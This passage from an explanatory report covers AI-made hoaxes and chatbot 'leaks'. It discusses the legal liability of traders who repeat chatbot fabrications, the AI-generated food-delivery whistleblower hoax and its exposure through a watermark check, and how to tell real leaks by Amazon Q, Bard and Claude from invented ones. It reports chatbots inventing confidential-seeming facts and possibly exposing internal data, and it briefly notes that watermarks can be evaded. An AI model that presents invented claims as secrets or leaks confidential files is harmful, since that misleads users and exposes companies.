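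AI could have more effect by increasing the number of people who attempt fake bids. Someone who would have been put off by having to write a bank letter may carry on if a chatbot can draft one in seconds, so a small company may have to deal with more false bidders. The FCA is seeing more fake approaches, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Primary market bulletin No. 62* (2026), but neither that summary nor the Woolcott case shows that AI is the cause.

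### The charges and the alternatives

Woolcott admitted one count of fraud by false representation, under the Fraud Act 2006, and three counts of making a false instrument, under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981. A false instrument is essentially a document that misrepresents its origin, such as one in the name of a bank that never wrote it. None of the four charges was for market manipulation, although Therese Chambers, a senior enforcement official at the FCA, called the bid a calculated attempt to make money by manipulating the market.

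Those offences can be proved even when a scheme fails early, as this one did. A person commits fraud by making a false statement with the necessary intent, and forgery by making a false document, even if nobody believes either. Prosecutors therefore did not have to show any effect on Touchstone's share price.

The main British and European rules on market manipulation are in the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR). The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and the two define manipulation in almost the same words. Manipulation includes spreading information that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about a security's price. It also includes using a "fictitious device" or other deception that is likely to affect the price, which fits an invented bidder well. Article 15 also forbids attempts, so the FCA could probably have pursued Woolcott under MAR even though the bid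 never became public. But breaches of the UK regulation lead to civil penalties such as fines, and the FCA wanted a criminal conviction.

The equivalent criminal offences are in the *Financial Services Act 2012* and carry a maximum of ten years in prison. Section 89 covers misleading statements made to induce someone to trade, even if the statement was made to someone else. Woolcott lied to Baay so that investors would buy, so section 89 seems to fit. Section 90 covers conduct that creates a misleading impression of an investment's price or value. That charge would have been harder to prove, because the executives were suspicious and investors never heard of the bid.

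In the United States, the usual basis for such a case is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which forbids material false statements and deceptive schemes in connection with buying or selling a security. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that a defendant must have intended to deceive, a requirement called scienter, and that carelessness is not enough. Lower courts also accept serious recklessness.

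Woolcott would have met the mental element of every one of these rules, because he knew that the bid was false. They differ much more for a person who repeats a model fabrication and believes it:

| Rule | Required state of mind | Could an honest believer break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by false representation (UK) | Dishonesty, knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue, and intent to make a gain or cause a loss | No |
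| Making a false instrument (UK) | Intent that someone accept the document as genuine and act on it to somebody's disadvantage | No |
| Market manipulation by spreading information (UK and EU MAR) | The person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading | Yes, if a reasonable person would have known |
| Misleading statements (section 89) | Knowledge or recklessness about the falsehood, and intent or recklessness about inducing someone to trade | Only if reckless |
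| Misleading impressions (section 90) | Intent to create the impression, plus either intent to induce trading or knowledge or recklessness about the falsehood, with gain or loss in view | Possibly, if the belief was unreasonable |
| Rule 10b-5 (US) | Intent to deceive or serious recklessness | Only if seriously reckless |

Only the company that runs the chatbot and the users who repeat its answers could break these rules, since the rules apply to people and companies and not to the model.

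MAR is the most plausible basis for holding the company liable, because "ought to have known" is an objective test. The FCA's *Primary Market Bulletin 62* (2026) explains the test through the case of Carillion, a construction group that went into liquidation in 2018 after publishing misleadingly positive statements about its finances. The question was whether a reasonable person in the position of Carillion or its directors ought to have known that the statements were misleading. The directors had received specific internal warnings about the construction business, and the FCA fined the former chief executive, Richard Howson, £237,700.

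An AI company knows that its models sometimes invent things, but that knowledge is much less specific than a warning about one particular answer. The argument would be stronger if the chatbot had kept repeating the false claim after someone reported it. Carillion is also a limited precedent for mere carelessness, because the FCA found that the directors had acted recklessly.

### A trader who believes the chatbot

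Suppose a trader asks a chatbot whether a small listed company has received a takeover offer, and the chatbot invents one at 180 pence a share. The trader believes it, buys shares and posts on an online forum that an offer at 180 pence is coming.

Buying the shares does not by itself spread false information, and it could be insider dealing only if a false secret can count as inside information. The post is riskier because, under MAR, the trader could be liable if a reasonable person would have known that the tip was false. The chatbot had no evident way of knowing about a secret bid, which is a better warning sign than the lack of a company announcement, since companies often keep real bids secret until a deal is close. A court might have excused an ordinary investor for missing this in 2023 more readily than it would now, and it would probably expect more of a professional trader in either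 year.

Section 89 depends on recklessness, which in English criminal law generally means that a person saw a risk and unreasonably took it. A trader who never doubted the answer was not reckless, even if the belief was foolish. But chatbots commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes, and a prosecutor could use it as evidence that the trader knew of the risk. American courts usually look for an extreme departure from ordinary care and a danger that the speaker knew about or that was too obvious to miss, so one careless post would probably not count as reckless there.

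Section 90, as worded, is the strictest of the criminal provisions. If the trader intends to create the impression that a bid is coming and to induce others to buy, the prosecution does not have to prove that the trader knew the impression was false. The trader has a defence if they can show they reasonably believed the post would not mislead anyone about the shares. An honest but unreasonable belief is not enough, so a trader who gullibly trusted a chatbot's answer could still be guilty of a crime.

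The trader's description of the source also matters. If the post says "ChatGPT told me there is a bid", that is a true account of the source, and readers can judge the claim for themselves. A trader who writes "Someone close to the deal told me" is knowingly lying. If that lie would affect a reasonable investor's decision, the post could break section 89 or Rule 10b-5 even if the trader sincerely expected an offer.

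Under MAR, it is also manipulation to take a position in a security, voice an opinion about it in the media and profit from the effect on the price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. A trader who bought before posting could fall under this rule even without knowing that the tip was invented. Posts on social media can lead to a conviction in the EU. Colliander mentions a recent decision in which Sweden's Svea Court of Appeal classed the hyping of shares on X as gross market manipulation.

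### What regulators have said about AI

In April 2026, five months before Woolcott's plea, the FCA warned in its bulletin that manipulators were approaching small listed companies directly. Conventus Law's *UK*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes how people making fake takeover approaches pose as genuine investors, then either leak news of the offer online or push the company to disclose it. Woolcott had planned both to leak the news and to push for disclosure.

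The note mentions AI only in a separate FCA warning to consumers about AI-generated videos in which well-known people appear to endorse an investment. Those videos are dangerous mainly because viewers trust a familiar face, whereas Woolcott relied on documents and a meeting. Chinese regulators addressed AI and false market information more directly in their 2025 campaigns.

The FCA advises directors to find out who the investors are, confirm that the offer is genuine and look at similar deals the investors have done. This advice applies whether or not a bidder used AI. Griffon Partners did not exist, so it had no past deals for directors to check.

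## The false food-delivery whistleblower of January 2026

The author of a forged leak that reached millions of people in January 2026 dealt with reporters only through Reddit and the messaging app Signal, whereas Woolcott had to meet Touchstone's chief executive in a hotel to keep his invented bid credible. The hoax was exposed within days, largely because one reporter could test a picture for a hidden mark left by the AI tool that made it.

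### The post

On 2 January 2026 a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a 586-word confession. The writer claimed to be a software engineer who was leaving a "major food delivery app" and was posting from a public library on a throwaway laptop. Pringle (2026) describes the accusations in *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim that a major delivery app gives drivers*. The writer alleged that the company delayed ordinary orders by five to ten minutes to make priority delivery look fast by comparison, and that its managers called drivers "human assets" and gave each one a hidden "desperation score". Drivers who took every badly paid order without hesitating would supposedly get a high score, and the app would then stop showing them better-paid orders.

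The post drew more than 87,000 upvotes and about 5,000 comments on Reddit, and a screenshot of it drew more than 36 million views on X, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax*. One person can account for several views, and many of those who saw the screenshot may not have believed it. But some news outlets lent the claims credibility, according to Jones (2026) in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*. Reddit's moderators eventually deleted the post.

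The post named no company, which would make it a weak basis for a defamation claim. But the hoaxer privately sent reporters a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page document, marked "Confidential" on every page, from Uber's supposed "Marketplace Dynamics Group, Behavioral Economics Division". Publishing that material would have turned a vague accusation against an industry into a specific one against Uber.

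### Why people believed it

Officials had already accused delivery companies of something similar. New York's attorney general alleged that from 2017 to 2019 DoorDash used customers' tips to cover pay it had promised workers. In an example from Restaurant Dive, a worker who accepts an order with guaranteed pay of $10 gets $10 whether the customer tips nothing or $9, so the tip only reduces what DoorDash pays. DoorDash paid $16.75 million to settle the New York case, without admitting the allegations, and $11.3 million to settle a similar one in Illinois. It had earlier settled with the DC Office of the Attorney General for $2.5 million.

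Uber once ran a secret tool called Greyball to avoid regulators, and the 18-page document included a passage on "Greyballing" protocols, a term borrowed from that tool's name.

The post also contained at least one real detail. It accused the company of charging a "regulatory response fee" and spending the money on lobbying against drivers' unions. In its public reply, *How DoorDash is Different*, DoorDash (2026) confirmed that it charges a Regulatory Response Fee in some places, but said the money helps cover the cost of complying with local rules. Readers who checked whether the fee existed may have been more likely to believe in the desperation score.

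Eleven days after the post, New York City published evidence that real delivery workers had lost tips. In *DCWP Report Shows Uber and DoorDash Drove $550 Million in Delivery Worker Pay Losses* (2026), the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says that Uber and DoorDash changed their apps in December 2023 to make tipping harder, just as a minimum pay rate for delivery workers took effect. Tips on the two apps now average $0.76 per delivery, compared with $2.17 on restaurant delivery apps that let customers tip at checkout. The department puts the total loss in tips at $554 million, although workers' overall pay rose over the same period because of the minimum rate.

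### Casey Newton's checks

Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, has said he wanted the story to be true. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* gives his account of the exchange, which began on Saturday 3 January.

Newton messaged the account through Reddit, and the hoaxer contacted him on Signal nine minutes later. Newton asked for proof of identity, and the hoaxer offered a badge with the name hidden, which looked plausible to him. He asked for more evidence, and on Sunday morning he received the document, which was full of charts, diagrams and formulas and described the system behind the desperation score.

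The document fooled him at first because it looked like many AI papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that parts of it were nonsense. But it became stranger as it went on. It supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including ones that had no place in a technical paper. Near the end, it proposed using Apple Watch data to find drivers in distress and listening through their phones for crying and arguments.

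The hoaxer had already told Newton that other reporters had the document and asked when he would publish. Newton then asked to speak to a current or former colleague, and the hoaxer replied, "Not really." At that point Newton became suspicious. He uploaded the badge to Google's chatbot Gemini, which can check for a watermark, and it responded, "Most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI." Newton demanded a name and a LinkedIn profile. The hoaxer wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.

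Newton also showed the document to a former engineer at a ride-hailing company, who found mistakes in it. The engineer said that such companies run experiments and describe them in narrow reports, but do not write down plans to exploit workers.

The watermark was the strongest evidence of a hoax. The refusal to give a name proves little by itself, because a frightened employee might also refuse. The oddities in the document were stronger evidence, but judging them depended on an engineer's sense of how companies behave. The watermark check directly tested the badge that the hoaxer had offered as proof. Gemini's answer covered editing as well as generation, so an honest employee might still have used a Google tool to hide the name on a real badge. Uber ruled this out when it confirmed that badges with the Uber Eats brand do not exist.

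Newton was lucky that the check was available. Google had added it to Gemini only about six weeks before the hoax, on 20 November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*).

### How software reads an image watermark

Google's watermark, SynthID, uses two neural networks that its designers trained together, as *SynthID-Image* describes (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). The encoder changes the pixels of a finished picture by amounts too small for people to notice. The decoder gives any picture a score, which tends to be high if the encoder has marked the picture and low if it has not. During training, the designers applied crops, compression, colour changes and other common edits to the pictures so that the decoder would learn to find the mark afterwards.

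A score has to become a verdict. The designers keep a set of pictures that they know to be unmarked, and compare the new picture's score with theirs:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (number of unmarked pictures + 1)

If four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score as high as the badge, p is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005, so such a high score would be very rare in a picture without the mark. A second comparison, with marked pictures, shows whether the score would be unusually low for a picture with the mark. If the two comparisons are inconclusive, the software can withhold a verdict. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, this can happen when a picture has too little detail to hold a watermark or when the edit was very small.

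In tests on 10,000 photographs, the decoder detected 99.98% of the marks after common edits and 99.72% when each edit was at its most severe. The threshold was set so that about 0.1% of unmarked pictures would trigger a false alarm. These are Google's own figures for a version of SynthID that it supplies to partners, and Gemini may use a different threshold. If they are roughly right, a marked picture is about a thousand times as likely to test positive as an unmarked one. A reporter who initially saw a one-in-five chance that a badge was AI-made would have to raise that estimate to more than 99% after a positive result.

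A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the forger may have used a tool that adds no mark. If the hoaxer had made the badge with another company's image generator, Newton's check would probably have found nothing, since Gemini recognised only Google's marks. On 7 October 2026 Google opened its detector website to everyone, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the site now also recognises marks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and is due to add Apple's. A forger can still choose a generator outside that group or try to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible, and say they aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

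### Why text detectors are weaker evidence

The detectors that people used on the Reddit post had no watermark to look for, so they could only estimate whether the text resembled the writing of language models more than the writing of people. The two overlap, because people can write smooth, orderly prose and a forger can ask a model for a ranting style or edit its output by hand.

The Verge ran the post through eight tools, and Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* quotes the results. Copyleaks, GPTZero, Pangram, Gemini and Claude rated it as probably AI-written, ZeroGPT and QuillBot rated it as human-written, and ChatGPT's result was inconclusive. The five dedicated detectors split three to two, so at least two of them were wrong, whoever wrote the post.

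One post can't establish an error rate for any of these tools. That would take a large collection of texts that resemble this post and whose authorship is known. A detector that rarely makes mistakes on student essays might do much worse on a short, angry post by someone who had disguised their style. The Verge's test shows at most that a reporter who had tried only QuillBot would have been reassured, while one who had tried only Pangram would not. Gowal and colleagues also consider detectors of AI-made content generally less reliable than methods that establish where it came from, though they made a watermark and so have an interest in saying this.

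Several Slashdot readers pointed out that even a perfect text detector would show only who chose the words. A real employee might ask a chatbot to rewrite a complaint so that managers could not recognise the style, and every accusation in it could still be true. A photograph of a badge, however, is supposed to record a real object. If an AI generated the whole picture, no badge was photographed and the proof of employment is false.

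An early version of the Verge's report also included Gemini's comments on the badge, such as one that some words were slightly misaligned. These comments are much weaker evidence than the watermark because they are a language model's guesses about what looks wrong, though they can appear in the same chat window as the watermark result.

### What a long document used to prove

Newton says that for most of his career he would have found the 18 pages highly credible, largely because they would have taken so long to produce. Few people would spend weeks on a technical paper to trick a reporter. With AI, the paper takes minutes to make and the badge takes seconds.

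The old rule required only that forgery be more trouble than it was worth to most people who might try it, not that it be impossible. A forger gains, on average, the value of success multiplied by the chance of success, and will go ahead if that outweighs the effort and expense.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a prankster values fooling a reporter at $500 and has a 10% chance of succeeding, so an attempt is worth $50. If the document takes 40 hours to write and the prankster values an hour at $20, the attempt costs $800 and isn't worth making. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $5, the expected gain is $45.

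Suppose a reporter receives 20 genuine documents each year, checking a document takes 10 hours, and a true story is worth 40 hours of work. Only one determined forger writes in when forgery is hard, but 80 do when it is easy. The third row adds a test that takes almost no time, catches three-quarters of the forgeries and never rejects a genuine document.

| Situation | Genuine | Forged | Chance that a document is genuine | Expected gain from checking it |
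|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery costs $800 | 20 | 1 | 95% | 28 hours |
| Forgery costs $5 | 20 | 80 | 20% | −2 hours |
| Forgery costs $5, after a quick test | 20 | 20 | 50% | 10 hours |

In the second row, the documents look the same as in the first and just as many are genuine, but the reporter would now do better to ignore all of the documents. The third row shows why an easy check like the one in Gemini matters so much, though its benefit disappears if forgers switch to tools that leave no mark.

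The rule never protected much against people with a lot to gain. Newton recalls the forged documents behind a 2004 *60 Minutes* report on George W. Bush's military service, and the fake emails that Russian intelligence mixed with authentic ones before the 2017 French election. A state that wants to influence an election can easily spare a few weeks of skilled work, so AI makes more difference to pranksters.

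It has also done little to reduce the work of checking. Newton says no good reporter would have published based on one document and an unknown source, but plenty would have spent time on it. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that the hoax had taken hours away from real leads, and that Russian influence operations deliberately waste reporters' time in this way. Nobody has established the motive in this case, which Mantzarlis assumed was only a prank. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* reports that Alex Schultz of Hard Reset, who also exchanged messages with the hoaxer, believed the aim was to defame Uber Eats by getting a reporter to publish a false scoop.

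### The companies' replies

DoorDash responded first, although the post had not named it and the badge turned out to point to its rival. On 3 January its chief executive, Tony Xu, wrote on X that the post was not about DoorDash and that he would fire anyone who tolerated such a culture. The company published its claim-by-claim denial the same day, saying that it had no desperation score and that drivers who accept more offers typically earn more over a shift.

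Andrew Macdonald, the Uber executive responsible for Uber Eats, wrote that the post was "definitively not about us" and that he suspected someone had made it up. An Uber spokesperson later told the Verge that the claims were fake and "dead wrong".

These denials were true as far as anyone knows, but they were weak evidence, because a guilty company would have said the same. Each company could also speak only for itself. Xu said that if the account was true, whoever was operating this way should be ashamed, so readers could still suspect a competitor.

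According to Axios, DoorDash wrote its denial partly as a source for language models, so that users who asked a chatbot about the desperation score would get an answer that drew on the company's version. Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean, its chief corporate affairs officer, said the company would have responded the same way if it had known the post was AI-generated. She compared the situation to a house fire, which has to be put out however it started.

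None of the coverage gives a figure for lost orders, customers or drivers at either company. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* judged that the post was directly harming no one, though it noted that the apps still had a poor reputation. Share prices would be hard to interpret because the post spread over a weekend. Investors could first react fully on Monday 5 January, by which time both companies had denied it and the whole market also had the capture of Venezuela's president to react to. The clearest harm was the time executives and reporters spent on the post.

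### The cost to real whistleblowers

A genuine insider at a delivery company would have behaved much like the hoaxer. A new account, a library connection, a hidden name and a refusal to involve colleagues are sensible precautions for someone who could lose a job. Since January 2026, they are also features of a famous hoax. If reporters respond as the second row of the table suggests, they will leave the 20 genuine documents unread along with the forgeries.

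No one has measured whether this is happening, but Newton's experience suggests that reporters will rely less on leaked documents and ask the source for a real name, a professional profile, or a colleague who can confirm the story. An honest source can supply these more easily than a forger, but only by taking on more risk.

The technical checks can also wrongly flag material from an honest source. A whistleblower who uses a chatbot to disguise their writing may set off a text detector, and one who uses an AI editor to hide the name on a badge may add a watermark to a real photograph. A company could cite either result to dismiss a true leak as an AI fake.

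Hoaxes like this one may also weaken the complaints already on record. Pixel Envy argues that the evidence that delivery platforms underpay and endanger workers is ample without a dubious Reddit post, and that believing such posts too readily creates confusion about the documented failures. Much of that evidence never depended on an anonymous source. New York City found the missing tips by comparing what customers paid on different apps, and since 26 January 2026 it has required delivery apps to offer a tip at checkout. The city's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January* credits its measures with returning more than $104 million to workers. A hidden score inside a company's software would be much harder to find from outside, and the public might learn of it only if an insider came forward and a reporter was still willing to look at the evidence.

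## Amazon Q and the problem of telling a real leak from an invented one

Casey Newton could expose the food-delivery hoax because the forged badge contained a hidden watermark. When a chatbot states a supposed secret in plain text, readers usually have no such mark to check and may be unable to tell a real disclosure from a guess. This problem arose with Amazon's chatbot Q in December 2023, when Newton's newsletter, Platformer, obtained internal documents in which Amazon staff warned that Q was "experiencing severe hallucinations and leaking confidential data".

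### Two complaints about Amazon Q

Amazon had announced Q days earlier at a developer conference and pitched it as more secure and private than rival chatbots. According to the data-centre trade publication DCD, the supposedly leaked data included the locations of Amazon's data centres, internal discount programmes and unreleased features. Staff rated the incident "sev 2", serious enough to page engineers at night. IT Brew's *Q, Amazon’s new generative AI, is reportedly ‘experiencing severe hallucinations’* (2023) adds that the incident forced engineers into the office over the weekend. One employee wrote of "apparent Q hallucinations" that might "induce cardiac incidents in Legal".

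A spokesperson told Platformer that some employees were sharing feedback through the usual internal channels, and that Amazon had found no security issue as a result. Amazon's denial to DCD was more direct: "Amazon Q has not leaked confidential information."

The same detail cannot be both a hallucination and a leak. Q leaked a data centre's address only if the address was correct and came from Amazon's files, in which case Q did not make it up. Both complaints can be true only if they concern different answers, or different parts of one answer, such as a real discount programme and a wrong percentage.

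The two faults also need different fixes. After a leak, engineers have to find out which confidential files the chatbot can draw on and remove them. After an invention, there is no file to find, so they have to make the model more likely to decline to answer when it lacks the information. A company that mistakes an invention for a leak wastes its engineers' time, but the opposite mistake leaves its secrets exposed.

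A real leak is easy to confuse with an invented one. *Amazon's AI Chatbot Q Leaks Confidential Data Due to Hallucinations*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, treats the hallucinations as the cause of the leak. It also warns of "bad legal advice that could cause health issues", which looks like a misreading of the employee's joke about heart attacks in the legal department.

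An outsider who saw one of Q's answers about data centres would have struggled to tell whether it was a real leak. Amazon guards the locations closely, but WikiLeaks published a list in 2018 of the sites as of 2015, and reporters have since found others in planning documents. Q could therefore have learned a correct address from public text, in which case it leaked nothing. An address that appeared in no public document might have been a secret or a mistake.

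Amazon could check any address against its own records, but it could not easily publish the result. If it called one address wrong and declined to comment on a second, readers would conclude that the second was right. A blanket denial avoids that problem, but readers have no way to check it.

The staff who wrote the documents could compare Q's answers with internal records, so their use of the word "leaking" deserves some weight. Their claim may also be compatible with Amazon's denial. Q was still in preview, and if the people questioning it were employees entitled to the information, Q could have drawn on files it should not have had without revealing a secret to any outsider. That is only a guess, because DCD's report gives the subjects of Q's answers but none of the answers.

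### What Bard and Claude produced about their own training

Two other cases are easier to judge because they concerned the companies' own training data and the companies gave more specific replies. In March 2023, the week Google opened Bard to the public, a screenshot spread in which Bard answered a question about where its dataset came from. The answer, reproduced in *Don’t trust AI to talk accurately about itself* (Willison, 2023), listed public datasets, data from other companies and "Google's internal data", including Gmail. Many people concluded that Google had trained a public chatbot on their private emails. Google replied from an official account that Bard "is not trained on Gmail data".

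Willison argued that Bard's answer could not be reliable either way, because the text used to train a model is written before the model exists and is unlikely to describe how it was trained. Once Bard had produced the words "Google's internal data", the names of Google's best-known products were a natural way to continue. Willison also pointed to Google's paper on LaMDA, the model behind Bard. It says that half of the training text came from conversations on public forums, and that general web text, programming sites, English Wikipedia and other web pages supplied 12.5% each. These sources add up to 100%, and email is not among them.

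In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss found that the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 would produce a long passage called a "Soul overview", about the character and values that Anthropic wanted the model to have. Weiss was used to models making up parts of their instructions, and initially suspected a hallucination. Willison (2025) says in *Claude 4.5 Opus’ Soul Document* that he saw the text but held off reporting it because nobody had confirmed it. At the start of December, Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's technical staff according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*, confirmed that the passage was "based on a real document", which Anthropic had used to train Claude.

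The information in the Claude text therefore had a way into the model. Nothing suggests that Google had given Bard an accurate description of its dataset, so Bard had nothing to disclose. It makes sense to look for a route into the model before trying any other test. Amazon Q is a harder case because a company might well give some internal documents to a chatbot it builds to answer questions about its own services.

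### Four tests and how they fail

The first step is to establish whether the chatbot produced the text at all. In June 2024 a viral post on X appeared to expose a Russian troll account by showing an error message about expired credits for GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) reports that the company investigated and found that the message could not have come from its models. The person behind the account, who was probably in the United States, had used those models to write earlier posts, apparently to provoke controversy. OpenAI's investigation ruled out its models as the source of the message more reliably than any analysis of the wording could have.

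**Repeated output** is what made Weiss take the Claude text seriously. He regenerated it ten times, and the only difference he saw was a dropped parenthetical. A chatbot normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so an invented passage will tend to change from one attempt to the next. Suppose that *q* is the average chance that a new attempt produces the same token as the original at each point, and that the text is *n* tokens long. If the choices are independent, then:

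chance of an exact repeat = *q*ⁿ

The Claude text was about 14,000 tokens long. Even if *q* were 0.999, a second attempt would reproduce an invented text of that length only about once in 1.2 million times. With the same *q*, it would reproduce an invented five-token launch date 99.5% of the time. Repetition is therefore strong evidence for a long document but almost no evidence for the short answers people usually want, such as a date or a price.

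Even a long repeated text may be false. If a developer sets a model to always choose the most likely token, an invention will come out nearly the same every time. The model may also have memorised something that someone made up. False statements can recur for years if they are a natural answer to a common question. In April 2025, two years after the Bard episode, Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* still warned that Gemini, Bard's successor, might occasionally generate the claim that Google used Gmail to train it. The test can also wrongly reject a real leak, because a model that has learned the gist of a genuine memo may word it differently each time.

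A checkable detail is evidence of a leak only if the model was unlikely to get it from public text or by guessing. A chatbot that picks a launch month at random will be right one time in twelve, and it can do better if the company launches something every September. Vantage Tripod, the unannounced character name that Google's AI produced, would be much harder to guess. Most details that an outsider can check today are already public, so they prove little. The more revealing details can't be checked until the company announces them. Anyone who had kept dated copies of Q's answers about unreleased features could have compared them with what Amazon later launched.

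Anthropic made such a comparison possible for the Claude text by publishing the official document on 21 January 2026, as Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution*. The official document has more than 35,000 tokens, two and a half times the length of the recovered text. Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising it, so the difference in length doesn't show that the model left out three-fifths of the original. Because of those revisions, if a sentence appears only in the recovered text, Claude may have invented it or Anthropic may have cut it.

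A correct detail can also mislead people about where it came from. In September 2023 Google let Bard search a user's Gmail with the user's permission, and said it would not train the model on what Bard found. A user who then saw Bard quote a private email might have taken it as proof of the old rumour that Google had trained Bard on Gmail, when Bard had just looked the email up.

**Independent recovery** means that several people obtain the same information separately. Askell referred to "model extractions" in the plural and called most of them "pretty faithful to the underlying document", which suggests that others besides Weiss recovered the text. But people who question the same model share one source, so they will all get its mistakes. Their results also stop being independent once the first version is online, because a chatbot with a search tool can find it there, as happened with Vantage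 Tripod. A chatbot is even more likely to repeat the supposed secret if the question includes it.

A human witness can seem more independent than another run of the same chatbot. The Register's *Google says it did not train its AI chatbot Bard* (2023) reports that Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google had fired, said the company had trained Bard on Gmail text. Lemoine had inside experience but no longer worked at Google when Bard launched, and his claim conflicts with Google's published figures for LaMDA.

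The maker's confirmation is usually the best evidence, because the maker can check its own files. Askell's statement was persuasive partly because Anthropic had no obvious reason to claim a stranger's invention as its own. A denial like the delivery companies' is weaker evidence, because chatbots are so well known for making things up that a company can plausibly dismiss almost anything as a hallucination.

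Denials often leave gaps as well. Skiff, which offered a rival email service, examined Google's wording in *Why won’t Google give a straight answer on whether Bard was trained*. Google had said that Bard "is not trained" on Gmail data and that it does "not use personal data" from Gmail to "improve" Bard. Skiff objected that neither statement covered the past, and that Google could decide for itself what "personal" meant. It also pointed out that Google had used users' emails to train an earlier Gmail feature that finishes their sentences. Skiff had a commercial reason to raise doubts, and its argument shows only that the denials were incomplete. Google's later FAQ replaces "improve" with "train", but it still uses the present tense and refers to personal data.

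Bard's claim was very probably false. But outsiders could not have inspected the training data, so the evidence against the claim comes almost entirely from Google's own statements and from general reasoning about how language models work.

### False leaks about unreleased products

Rumours about products are easier to settle, because the company eventually releases the product or doesn't. It is often harder to find out whether an AI was involved in the rumour.

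As the Super Bowl ended in February 2026, word spread of a supposedly leaked advertisement for OpenAI's first hardware device. *OpenAI’s supposedly ‘leaked’ Super Bowl ad with ear buds* (Lawler, 2026) describes a Reddit thread in which a supposed employee complained that the advertisement had not run and seemed to post the whole video by accident. The video showed the actor Alexander Skarsgård with wraparound earbuds and a shiny orb. Before the game, a fake headline attributed to the trade magazine Ad Age had also circulated, saying that OpenAI had changed its advertisement. Ad Age disowned the headline, and OpenAI confirmed to Marketing Brew (2026) that the video was a hoax.

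Skarsgård's representatives told Business Insider that he really had starred in the video, which looked like a typical deepfake, and supplied a behind-the-scenes clip. Three content creators also said that a marketing agency called BrandWorks had offered to pay them to post about an OpenAI campaign that would tease a new device. Nobody has established that AI made the video, and the best evidence suggests an ordinary film shoot. Even a perfect deepfake detector might have classified the footage as genuine, which would have led some viewers to believe the device was real. The hoaxers presumably spent the most money, on filming and promotion. OpenAI's executives had to issue denials, but none of these reports mentions a financial loss to the company.

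The maker of the *Grand Theft Auto VI* "social experiment" clip of November 2025 admitted that it was made with AI. Push Square's *GTA 6 Gameplay 'Leaks' Are AI-Generated Nonsense, Creator Owns Up After Backlash* (2025) quotes the admission: "I have NO real leaked information about GTA 6". According to GosuGamers, the clip drew eight million views in just over 24 hours, even though X displayed a warning note from users beneath it. IBTimes UK's *Rockstar Games GTA 6 Hype Hits A Snag* reports that the maker apologised to disappointed fans and said the post had earned no money, and no one has described any harm beyond that disappointment.

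The fakes became a bigger nuisance in August 2026, when real footage was also circulating. A hacker or group called Cyberleek began releasing clips of the game on 18 August, and its publisher, Take-Two, had many of them removed. For *Real GTA 6 Leaks Are Hard To Spot In 2026*, Zwiezen (2026) searched X for the leaks and found them mixed with AI-made clips, including one of a character walking around a theme park. One real leak reportedly showed basketball, but the second search result for it could be an AI-made basketball scene. Many YouTube channels illustrated their reports on the real leaks with AI-made footage, because showing the real clips might have got them into trouble. Not all of them labelled it clearly.

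Viewers had few reliable ways to tell real clips from fake ones. GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6's leaks prove AI disinformation is more rampant than you think* lists odd camera movements and bad spelling as signs of a fake, but describes only one sure sign of a genuine leak, the visible watermark that Cyberleek put on its footage to promote a cryptocurrency. That mark is much weaker evidence than the hidden watermark in the Uber Eats badge, since anyone can paste a visible logo onto a fake. A takedown did not prove that a clip was real either, because copyright claims removed AI-made fan videos from YouTube, according to Notebookcheck's *GTA 6 trailer #3 release anticipated as Take-Two targets fake AI-generated leaks*.

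The game's developer, Rockstar, said nothing for eight days. Its statement on 26 August included an apology for the lack of official information, according to Walker (2026) in *Rockstar Finally Releases A Statement On The GTA 6 Leaks*. PlayStation LifeStyle's *'Heartbreaking for Our Team'* (2026) quotes Rockstar as acknowledging that gameplay videos had leaked. Such a general acknowledgement cannot show whether any particular clip is real. Rockstar had the same difficulty as Amazon, because naming the fakes would have helped people find the real leaks.

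The confusion could have hurt both Rockstar's staff and its fans. Zwiezen worried that people would expect features they had seen only in AI-made clips, then accuse the studio of removing those features. That was a prediction, and the theft of the real footage probably hurt the developers much more than the fakes did.

Some fake leaks about the game needed no AI. Earlier in August, gaming sites repeated a rumour that Netflix's Portuguese website had accidentally revealed a three-episode preview of *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Parreno (2026), in *GTA 6 Rumor Debunked*, reports that a fan spotted the forgery because the list of episodes was in the wrong place on the page. The fan then made a more accurate fake in two minutes with the kind of developer tools built into ordinary web browsers. Checking the same public detail would not have exposed this second fake.

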